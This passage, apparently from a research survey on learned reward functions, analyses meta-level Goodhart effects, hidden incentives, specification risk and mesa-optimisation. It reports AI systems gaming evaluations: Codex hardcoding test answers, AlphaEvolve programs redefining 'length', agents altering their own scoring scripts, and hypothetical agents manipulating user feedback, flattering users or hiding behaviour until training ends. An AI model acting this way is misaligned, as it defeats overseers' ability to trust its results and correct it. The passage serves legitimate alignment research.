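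The first attempt at further meta-training Disco103 on two-agent tasks did not help. The team adjusted the rule for 512 outer updates, using lifetimes of only 128 steps, and then trained new agents with the adjusted rules. In Overcooked, the best adjusted rule improved scores with unfamiliar partners by 0.21, compared with 0.38 for the original rule. In navigation, the gains were 0.05 and 0.10, respectively.

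### What predicts transfer

The range of training tasks is the best-supported predictor of transfer. DiscoRL improved as its developers added more environments, and more varied and complex ones, but the total amount of experience increased too. The earlier comparison with LPG used only three sets of environments, which differed in both size and kind. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, isolated the number of tasks by drawing sets of different sizes at random from a single family of grid worlds. They trained an LPG rule on each set and tested the rules on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Rules trained on more grid worlds did better overall, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four games.

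Random grid worlds are often too easy or impossible, so Jackson and colleagues also looked for a way to choose useful ones. Their method, GROOVE, trains a second agent in each world with an ordinary algorithm such as A2C and calculates

$$\text{algorithmic regret} = J_{\text{A2C}} - J_{\eta}$$

where $J_\eta$ is the final return of the agent trained with the learned rule. The regret is close to zero in a trivial world, where both agents succeed, and in an impossible one, where both fail. It is high where the learned rule has something to catch up on, and the outer loop returns to those worlds more often. After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE had a higher average score than LPG on 39 Atari games and a lower one on 17, though both remained below the best hand-designed algorithms. Other ways of choosing worlds, based on errors in value estimates, did not improve transfer consistently.

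Algorithmic regret is zero even in a solvable world where both A2C and the learned rule fail, though such a world might be the most useful one for discovering something that A2C lacks. A stronger reference algorithm would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Transfer also depends on a learned signal's inputs, because they determine what details of the training tasks the signal can rely on. LPG's rule never receives states or actions, so it cannot store the location of a goal or the meaning of a move. EPG's loss receives both, and its successful transfers all stayed within one family of robots. More detailed evidence comes from *RLDISCOVER*, which tested four evolved programs on nine locomotion tasks. Changes that compress each number separately, such as with a logarithm-like function, carried over fully, while changes based on running statistics did not. Unlike a fixed function, which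 treats a number the same way on every task, a running average depends on how an agent's experience develops. This evidence is limited because the comparison includes only one program for each source task, and one of those was an early version that evolution later replaced.

Running statistics are not always a handicap, however. Disco103's lifetime memory seems to work like a running statistic, and on Catch the rule could handle much smaller rewards with this memory than without it. The effect of a running statistic may depend on whether it adjusts quickly enough to the new task.

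Nobody has found a quick test that reliably predicts transfer. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* used ordinary scores from the first 65,656 steps of 80 navigation and wind-formation runs to forecast how well agents would work with unfamiliar partners after 1.05 million steps. Adding a measure of how strongly an agent's learning responds to its partner's learning did not make the forecast more accurate. That measure was very noisy, with repeated measurements of Disco103 agents correlating at only 0.12 in one task and −0.07 in the other.

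## When optimising the learned signal defeats the designer's purpose

A learned signal can transfer well to new agents and tasks and still be a bad one, if the outer loop chose it with a flawed measure of success. Three quantities describe this problem:

- $W(\eta)$ is what the designer wants, the true worth of the agents that train with $\eta$.
- $F(\eta)$ is the outer objective, the score that the outer loop measures for those agents.
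- $\eta$ is the learned signal. The return it gives an agent need not resemble either $W$ or $F$.

A meta-level Goodhart effect occurs when the outer loop moves from $\eta$ to an $\eta'$ that scores better and is worth less:

$$F(\eta') > F(\eta) \quad \text{but} \quad W(\eta') < W(\eta)$$

The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a milder and more common case, $W$ still rises, but by less than $F$.

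Ordinary reward hacking resembles this meta-level effect, but in it the policy exploits a fixed reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that shifts a model towards outputs that score well on a proxy reward and worse on the true objective. The bicycle that circled for its bonus is an example. An outer loop with a sound objective would correct the bicycle's behaviour by changing the bonus, much as BARFI did in its grid world. In the meta-level effect, the agent may follow its learned reward exactly as intended, and the fault lies in the score used to select that reward.

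Overfitting means that the score measures what the designer wants, but the outer loop trained on too few tasks. Testing on new tasks of the same kind reveals overfitting because the score drops. If the score omits safety, this test won't reveal the problem, because the score omits safety on the new tasks too.

A policy can learn a different goal from the intended one even if the outer objective and the learned signal are both sound. An agent that trains only in mazes with green exits may learn to look for green things rather than exits. A better outer objective does not prevent this unless the outer loop also tests agents in situations where the two goals call for different behaviour.

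### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose an outer loop scores 100 candidate rewards. Each score $F = W + X$ is the candidate's true worth $W$ plus an independent measurement error $X$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winning score averages $2.51 \times 1.41$, or about 3.5. Worth and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winning score is measurement error, and the winner's true worth is only about 1.8.

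The search was still worthwhile. A reward picked at random is worth 0 on average, and the truly best of the 100 would be worth 2.5. Searching more also helps. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7.

Selecting the highest score inflates the result even if the candidates don't differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real ranking confirmed that this practice gives an advantage even when the versions are identical or nearly so.

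Normal errors are mild, because very large ones almost never happen. Now suppose that one candidate in a hundred exploits a bug in the evaluation that adds 10 to its score and has nothing to do with its worth. These are the averages for the winner:

| Candidates | Score, no bug | True worth, no bug | Score, with bug | True worth, with bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
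| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 greatly raises the winner's score but lowers its true worth, which is a meta-level Goodhart effect in the strict sense. This happens because a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one candidate with the bug. If exploiting the bug also reduces true worth by 2 units, the winner of 100 is worth about −0.5, less than a candidate picked at random.

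At 1,000 candidates the worth recovers a little, because about ten candidates have the bug and the outer loop can again choose between them by worth. This recovery depends on all bugs being the same size. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are not very rare, a longer search keeps finding larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assumed that worth and error are independent and proved that, if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the worth, the average worth of the candidates that reach a required score falls back towards the average of all candidates as that score rises. Under the same assumption, if the error's tail is light, like that of a normal distribution, and worth has no upper bound, the average worth instead grows without limit.

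Intuitively, if the goal and the error are both normally distributed, a high total most likely comes from moderately large values of both, but if the error is heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from a single extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds that score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

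It isn't clear how often outer loops face errors like these. Kwa and colleagues found that rewards from two language reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and they doubt that error and worth are independent in practice. Training runs can be more erratic, and the score of one *RLDISCOVER* program varied about a thousandfold between random seeds.

### Four mechanisms

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following Manheim and Garrabrant. All of them can occur in an outer loop:

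- **Regressional:** the score correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the winner is partly lucky, as in the example with normal errors.
- **Extremal:** strong optimisation reaches cases where the usual relation between score and goal breaks down. Forward speed is a fair measure of a robot's walking until the search finds a way to move fast by flailing.
- **Causal:** score and goal go together only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. Selecting for length then produces long answers that are no better.
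- **Adversarial:** the system under optimisation manipulates the measure.

The regressional kind is the easiest to correct, because the designer can estimate how much of a score is luck. In the example, a reward that scored 3 in a single run has an estimated worth of 1.5. Averaging over nine runs reduces the error variance to 1/9, so a reward that averaged 2 over nine runs has an estimated worth of $2 / (1 + 1/9) = 1.8$, and the outer loop should select it despite its lower score.

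### Where the gap comes from

A truncated horizon can cause this failure. If the outer loop scores only early training, it selects learned signals that produce fast initial progress. The first losses from Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG) ruined policies that trained for longer than the outer loop had measured.

Clipping, as in the Atari experiments that count every gain in score as +1, can also make the outer objective differ from the designer's. Suppose one learned reward leads an agent to collect five coins worth 1 point each, and another leads it to defeat one enemy worth 100. The clipped outer objective is 5 for the coins and 1 for the enemy, so it ranks the first learned reward higher even though the second earns more of the designer's points.

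A score that leaves out some of what the designer wants has a similar effect. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must under-invest in the qualities they omit. A complete score is hard to design. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a racing game, notes that a measure of overall success can be as difficult to design as a reward, since success may be too vague or too complex to express as a number.

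Unrepresentative tasks cause a gap that can look like overfitting, but adding more tasks from the same source doesn't close it. For example, a reward that the outer loop selected on a thousand flat floors may still be wrong for stairs.

The last source of this problem is an outer objective that the agents can influence. Even when the score is accurate, optimising it can select for behaviour that the designer was relying on the learning algorithm to avoid.

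### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that adding an outer loop can change which incentives a learner responds to, without any change to its reward. Their clearest test is a game that an agent plays against its own past self:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
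| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The designer wants an agent that ignores its effect on the future, so the agent learns with a discount factor of zero. It should therefore always defect, which is the correct behaviour in this test. The incentive to cooperate still exists, but the learning algorithm hides it from the agent.

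Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies the copies' step sizes. Agents that always cooperate earn 0 per step and agents that always defect earn −0.5, so the outer loop tends to copy cooperators.

Policy-gradient agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop but often did with it, especially in large populations (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000 agents) and with short intervals. They did so even when the outer loop acted after every step and scored only the latest reward. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is likely to be receiving the benefit when the outer loop scores it. When the outer loop used a policy-gradient method, the effect appeared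 only at intervals longer than one step.

In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guesses were zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at first and reduced it later. Ordinary gradient descent kept its guesses near zero, while population-based training produced learners that sacrificed immediate accuracy to make later predictions easier.

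Hidden incentives can also appear without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount of zero and no outer loop ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the experimenters set up its first memory and starting state in a particular way.

The team also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes users more interested in similar ones, and users who like what they see return more often. A recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by learning what users like or by changing which users visit and what they like. Twenty recommenders trained in parallel, and every ten steps the outer loop replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, but the user base and the users' interests also shifted faster, and interests shifted further. Among equally accurate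 recommenders, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less change when accuracy was lower.

The environment contains these effects by design, so the tests don't measure how strong they are on real platforms. The outer loops also selected the agents' weights, which gives them more direct control than tuning a reward. Still, a learned reward could produce the same result in the game. A bonus of more than 0.5 for cooperating is enough to make an agent with a discount of zero cooperate, and an outer loop that adds up reward over several steps would favour that bonus. This is a calculation from the payoffs, and Krueger and colleagues did not test it.

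### What recent outer loops have done

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the closest case to reward design, compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code, trains a policy with each, and revises them based on the results. Most of these systems use the benchmark's own score as the outer objective. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the resulting policies and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so naturally.

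Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. Another high-scoring policy controlled a robot that scratches a patient's itch. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That policy did poorly on a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences.

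The benchmark is at least partly at fault. The team wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned about as much as the trained ones. The study is small, and the team rated finished policies instead of following them from round to round. The results therefore show a large gap between $F$ and $W$, but not that further search made $W$ fall.

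Noise has also stalled outer loops. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that compete in machine-learning contests by repeatedly revising their solutions. When the agents measured and reported their own validation scores, their average standing did not improve with two more days of search. It was the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. With a fixed evaluation whose answers the agents could not see, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

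Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this kind of stagnation, which earlier work had blamed on overfitting, to lucky data splits and faulty evaluation code. Under the fixed evaluation, choosing the final solution by the score the search had optimised worked almost as well as choosing it by a score the search had never used, which would be surprising if the agents had memorised the data. In some runs, a bug similar to the one in the selection example gave a solution a perfect validation score and blocked all later progress.

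*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of deliberate exploitation. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote software to identify Quran verses in speech transcripts, keeping each change that lowered an error score. They searched over programs rather than learned rewards, but the search likewise ran unattended against a fixed measure. The evaluation reused the same recordings each time and printed the right answer after every mistake. Over three runs each, Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, but Codex's final programs had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's had none.

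Searches over code can also exploit the evaluation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that such exploits are a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. One program defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Another AI model reviewed experiments before they started and caught common loopholes, but new ones still appeared during the search.

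Other outer loops have made gains that carried over to new benchmarks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites a research agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it improves scores hidden from the agent. In one eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites and raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent also beat the original on four benchmarks not used for selection. On a separate set of programming tasks, the agent exploited the measure in 12 of 38 cases (32%), down from 21 (55%), though with so few cases the size of the drop is uncertain. One of the accepted changes repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed. The repair was harmless, but it shows that the agent could alter how its own work was scored.

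Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested their gains on held-out measures. Their AI researchers searched for training methods to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy, and tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per fault. For all ten faults, the highest-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark withheld from the AI researchers. The best methods also improved behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

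Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to help choose which methods to test on the conversations and the larger models, so the conversations are the less biased test. They also warn that each best score is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy attempts. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of ten such attempts averages 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level.

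Worse effects have been predicted but not yet observed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that stronger language models will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. Chen and colleagues expect that a more determined AI researcher could tamper with scoring or hide unfavourable runs, and note that theirs did not try hard to avoid detection. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think true overfitting may appear as agents get more computation. For rewards learned by meta-gradient, as in LIRPG, the strict effect, in which a change to $\eta$ raises $F$ but lowers $W$, is also only a prediction. None of these studies tracked both $F$ and $W$ while such a reward was being learned.

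### Remedies and their evidence

**Held-out objectives** have the best support. In the selection example, a fresh measurement of the winner averages 1.8, which reveals the inflation but doesn't change the choice. To improve the choice, the outer loop can average several runs of each candidate. With four runs for each of 100 candidates, the winner's true value is about 2.2. Running 400 candidates once each takes the same number of runs and gives about 2.1.

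Askarbekuly and colleagues repeated their experiment with recordings that the agents could not see. They also stopped printing the right answers, told the agents about the hidden test and isolated the runs from one another. Codex no longer wrote any answers into its code. Because they made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Testing on held-out data removes the effects of luck and memorisation, but it does not correct an error in the definition of success. The humanoid that hops backwards would score just as well on held-out episodes with the same reward. Designers need measures that can fail in different ways. Chen and colleagues found that methods optimised on only one benchmark did not generalise. When they used several benchmarks, they combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes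 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, rather than the 60% an arithmetic mean would give.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested an early-stopping rule that ends training before the true reward can start to fall, given a limit on how far the proxy reward differs from it. The rule worked in every test but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The tests only covered policies trained on a fixed reward. Using the rule in an outer loop would also require a limit on how wrong that loop's objective might be.

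Stopping early can also be a mistake. In the second experiment with hidden recordings, Claude stopped after 7 to 12 attempts and Codex after 8 to 22. Codex's extra work on the visible score was partly wasted, but it didn't harm the main task, where Codex's held-out error was 0.085 against Claude's 0.121. However, one Codex program wrongly accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that early stopping, clipped rewards and penalties for moving far from the original policy all limit the gain without distinguishing real progress from exploitation.

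Limits on the reward class can rule out particular failures. Potential-based shaping, for example, cannot change the optimal policy, whatever the outer loop selects. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic failure in their theorems, but this applies to the reward being optimised, which here is the outer objective. Bounding that objective helps an outer loop that averages over candidates, because one extreme score can no longer dominate the update. It does little for a loop that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, since a candidate with a bug still reaches the top score. Simplicity is not enough either, since most of the rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* were weighted sums that a person could read.

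Krueger and colleagues addressed hidden incentives by **separating agents from the effects of their actions**. They rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that another agent received the benefit of cooperating. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, except in small populations with very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20%. In the news recommender, rotation did not noticeably reduce the shift in users. The copies had come to differ, so agents moved between groups of users who needed different recommendations.

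## Does learning the reward remove specification risk or move it?

Held-out tests and repeated measurements make an outer loop's score more trustworthy, but somebody still has to decide what to score. This leads to the suspicion that learning the reward only relocates specification risk, the risk that an optimiser's objective differs from what its designer wants. The argument has four premises:

1. An outer loop selects the learned reward by how well its agents do on the outer objective.
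2. People have to state that objective or supply the data that define it.
3. Errors in the objective pass down to the learned reward, and from there to the agents.
4. The outer loop needs further choices that can go wrong: the training tasks, the length of a lifetime, the class of possible rewards and the type of agent.

The conclusion is that the risk has moved to the outer objective and to these choices.

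### How well the premises hold

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but the outer objective often doesn't determine a unique reward. In the two-armed bandit, for example, rewards that differed tenfold produced the same policy. This is harmless while agents stay on the training tasks. On other tasks, two rewards that scored equally during the search may lead to very different behaviour, and the outer objective provided no basis for choosing the better one.

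The second premise holds even when nobody writes a formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. The proxy may come from the designer's choices between pairs of partial histories, up to a maximum length. The designer still supplies these choices, and consequences beyond that length affect the choices only if the designer foresees them.

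Errors do pass down, as the third premise says, but a restricted reward class can block some of them and a long search can magnify others (a meta-level Goodhart effect). An outer loop can also delete something the designer got right. If the designer had cared about torque, for example, deleting the shaping rewards for low torque would have been a mistake, and a hand-written reward with a large enough torque penalty would have served better.

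The fourth premise is true but less damaging than it looks, because designers who write rewards by hand make similar choices. They train an agent, watch it, edit the reward and try again, usually with one type of agent on a few tasks. This is also an outer loop, with the designer's judgement as its objective. Automation allows far more attempts but replaces that judgement with a score, which can be high even when anyone watching could see that something is wrong, such as a humanoid hopping backwards.

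Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because they show only that some risk remains, not that as much remains as before. A hand-written reward has to both measure success and guide a particular agent towards it. Learning the reward could remove mistakes in how it guides the agent without correcting mistakes in how success is measured.

### The case for a real reduction

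An outer objective can be simpler than a hand-written reward because it doesn't have to be easy to learn from. A designer training a delivery robot directly might reward things like progress towards the door, upright posture and smooth movement, and each of these terms is a guess about how to do the job. The outer objective could be that the parcel arrives undamaged.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a hand-written reward has six terms, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.9^6$, about 47%. An outer objective with a single term has a 10% chance of a mistake, but the designer also has to make the four choices in the fourth premise. If each of those has a 5% chance of being wrong, the total risk is 27%. At 15% each, it is 53%, which is worse than writing the reward by hand. Whether learning the reward reduces specification risk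 therefore depends partly on how often designers get these choices wrong.

The outer loop also needs a score only once per training run, or once per stretch of training, so people can take more care over each score. The search for reward formulas by Cheng and colleagues needed 40 to 128 training runs. An expert could examine every resulting agent for an hour in at most 128 hours. *Evolved Policy Gradients* trained 1.28 million agents, so the same review would take 1.28 million hours. Careful human judgement is therefore a realistic outer objective only if the search needs few training runs or people check a small sample.

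A separate objective also lets designers state their actual preferences. Someone who hand-tunes a reward for a planner with limited look-ahead has to misstate those preferences to compensate. An outer loop puts the distortion in the learned reward instead and leaves the stated objective unchanged. The outer loop can also correct bad advice, as the tests with reversed hints showed. However, the objective in those tests was correct by construction, so they are evidence only about errors in the advice.

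An outer objective can be simpler than a hand-written reward without being closer to what the designer wants. For a delivery robot, the objective "the parcel arrives undamaged" doesn't penalize hurting a cat asleep on the stairs. A reward for smooth movement might have protected the cat by accident, but the outer loop would remove that reward if rough movement delivered more parcels.

### User feedback as the outer objective

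The objective may not have to be right in advance. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that users keep revising it while the agent learns.

Silver and Sutton object to training on experts' opinions because an expert who judges health advice before anyone has followed it can't recognise advice that is better than the expert's own understanding. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good rather than giving an expert opinion of the recipe.

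A general assistant needs more than one such signal. In their sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. In its simplest form this could be a weighted sum,

$$r_\eta = \sum_k w_k(\eta, \text{goal})\, g_k$$

where the $g_k$ are measured signals and the weights depend on what the user has requested. For a request to improve fitness, the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then tunes $\eta$. A footnote adds that one can view human feedback as the overall objective, which the system maximises by constructing an intrinsic reward. That is the optimal reward problem with user feedback as the objective reward.

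Silver and Sutton argue that people could often correct a misaligned reward step by step. For example, a reward for making paperclips could change at the first signs of human concern, before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

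Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from this kind of learning but thinks the plan would fail (Byrnes, 2025, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). He argues that a capable agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Human feedback would add another reward signal to exploit, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the person giving it. Silver had said on a DeepMind podcast that a system with the overall goal of human well-being would adapt when people showed distress. Byrnes replies that such an agent could also gain by suppressing the signs of distress.

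He has a separate objection to the two-level design. In his example, a "good" button and a "bad" button tune about 100 coefficients of the agent's reward, and he calls the set of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting would make a powerful agent dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

This goes further than the relocation argument, since it would apply even if the outer objective were perfect. It also needs a stronger assumption, that the reward class contains no safe reward. The assumption is false for weak agents, as many of the small experiments with learned rewards show. For agents that can deceive or coerce people, Byrnes supports it with examples and offers to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down. This is a fair challenge but not a proof. Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't include a reward that would meet the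 challenge, and their correction process works only if harm shows up in the feedback in time and the agent can't control the feedback.

The two sides disagree less about present systems. Byrnes expects the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and editing its reward to keep working for quite a while. He argues that the cycle breaks down when an agent can foresee the edit and plan around it, for example by hiding its behavior. In the comments under his post, he concedes that an agent that never stops learning seldom faces unfamiliar situations for long, because each new experience becomes training data. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids, neither of which can be corrected by trial and error.

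In the same discussion, Byrnes predicted that AI companies would soon train out the flagrant lying and cheating seen in models such as OpenAI's o3. Another commenter expected such patches to work in every case people test but fail in more extreme ones. Coding agents were still exploiting their scores in 2026, when Codex wrote the answers to a speech-recognition test into its programs, so the problem has lasted longer than an optimistic reading of "soon" would suggest.

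Sutton and Byrnes also exchanged replies on X in April 2025. That June, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) restated Byrnes's position, including a point from his April post that engineers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. The code can call a language model to read a written goal, which makes this less of a barrier. Byrnes had already answered that a learned component changes how the reward is exploited but doesn't prevent it from being exploited.

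Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and that Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on LPG and DiscoRL, will run its reinforcement learning work. The company confirmed his hiring. It now has the people and money to build a two-level system, but that doesn't answer Byrnes's objections.

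### Treating the stated objective as evidence

In both proposals so far, the agent maximises whatever reward it currently has. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They contrast this with the optimal reward problem, in which the agent is limited and the designer knows the goal, whereas inverse reward design assumes that the designer makes mistakes.

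The central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let $w$ be a possible set of true weights on features such as time spent on grass or on lava. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals that an agent collects in the training environment when it follows the stated reward. Then

$$P(w \mid \text{stated reward}) \;\propto\; P(w)\, \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

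where $P(w)$ is the agent's prior belief and $\beta$ (here no longer a step size) describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the numerator over all the rewards the designer could have stated. Without it, weights that make every possible behaviour look good would have an unfair advantage.

If the training map contains dirt and grass but no lava, the agent crosses no lava whatever reward the designer states, so the lava weight drops out of the formula and the agent's belief about it stays at its prior. If the prior gives equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and 10, the average is 0, and an agent that maximises expected reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the agent plan for the worst of several weights drawn from its beliefs. In this example, it would act as if each lava cell had a reward of −10 and would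 take any detour that lost less reward than crossing the lava.

The experiments used small grid worlds where lava appeared only at test time, on about 5% of the map. Agents that used the inference entered lava much less often than agents that took the stated reward literally. The inference also worked when the agent had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw numbers per cell. Agents performed worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

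One limitation of the method is that a cautious agent avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. The prior also has to include something close to the true reward, and the model of the designer doesn't cover systematic errors. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states another condition, which is that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. If the designer has never settled what they want, the method has no definite reward to infer.

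One could apply the same idea to an outer objective. If a designer has checked a score only on flat floors, the outer loop could keep a set of plausible objectives $F_w$ that agree on flat floors and differ on stairs, then choose

$$\max_\eta\, \min_w\, F_w(\eta)$$

The 2017 work does not test this extension, which would also move some of the risk, to the prior and the model of the designer's mistakes. The move could still be worthwhile because a wrong score can send the whole search in a harmful direction, while a prior that is too broad mostly makes the system overly cautious. However, a prior that omits the true objective would not protect against harmful behavior in this way.

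### Agents with a different goal from their training objective

Even with a correct outer objective and a sound learned reward, an agent may learn the wrong goal, like the one that looks for green things instead of exits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this problem. Training selects a network by a base objective. If the network itself searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an internal objective, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the internal objective is its mesa-objective. Outer alignment means the base objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective.

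In the paper's maze example, every door in training is red. If the doors are blue after training and other objects are red, the agent may competently navigate to the red objects instead.

A learned reward creates three gaps instead of the usual two: between what people want and the outer objective, between the outer objective and the learned reward, and between the learned reward and the agent's own goal. The second gap may be deliberate, since a reward that differs from the objective can help a limited agent. It becomes a problem on tasks that the outer loop never scored.

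The outer loop can narrow the last gap by testing agents with blue doors, since it will then favour rewards that produce agents which look for doors. This is a further reason to think that learning the reward reduces specification risk, and the relocation argument leaves it out. Such testing fails against what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which an agent understands the base objective and complies only until training can no longer change the agent, because that agent would score well on every test. They call their analysis of when this happens speculative.

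The experiments with simulated ants include a failure that resembles the red doors example. Agents trained with RL² on targets to their right kept walking right when the targets moved to the left. Hubinger and colleagues name RL² among the research closest to producing mesa-optimisers, but the ants' behaviour doesn't show that any network was searching for ways to go right, because a fixed habit would look the same. The result is equally bad for the designer either way, although a habit is less worrying than a goal because it doesn't lead the agent to devise new ways of going right.

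### An assistant tuned to user ratings

Consider an assistant that teaches Spanish. Its learned reward combines lesson completion, quiz scores and signs that the user is pleased, and the outer loop tunes the weights to raise the average user rating after one week. The designer wants people to know more Spanish a year later. Suppose three settings of the reward give these results (the numbers are invented):

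| The learned reward favours | Rating after a week, out of 5 | Exam mark after a year, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quizzes and frequent praise | 4.7 | 52 |
| Hard quizzes and frank correction | 4.2 | 71 |
| Flattery and requests for five stars | 4.9 | 45 |

The outer loop picks flattery, and testing with new users would confirm the choice. According to Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind calls this "social reward hacking", because flattery is the most efficient way for an AI that seeks users' approval to win it. On the relocation view, the error came from choosing ratings and the one-week horizon. The sample may add to this error, because users who give up on the first day may never leave a rating.

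Defenders of learned rewards would point out that hand-written rewards can fail too. A reward of one point per completed lesson might produce ten-second lessons. Users would rate those badly, so the outer loop would correct that mistake, but it would not correct the flattery.

Silver and Sutton's approach would use the exam as a grounded signal and let users revise their ratings after seeing their marks. If the outer objective becomes the rating plus $c$ times the exam mark, it favours hard quizzes once $c$ exceeds about 0.027, which makes ten extra marks worth at least 0.27 of a star. Somebody has to choose $c$, and the evidence arrives a year late. Until then the error persists, and users who never take the exam may never discover it.

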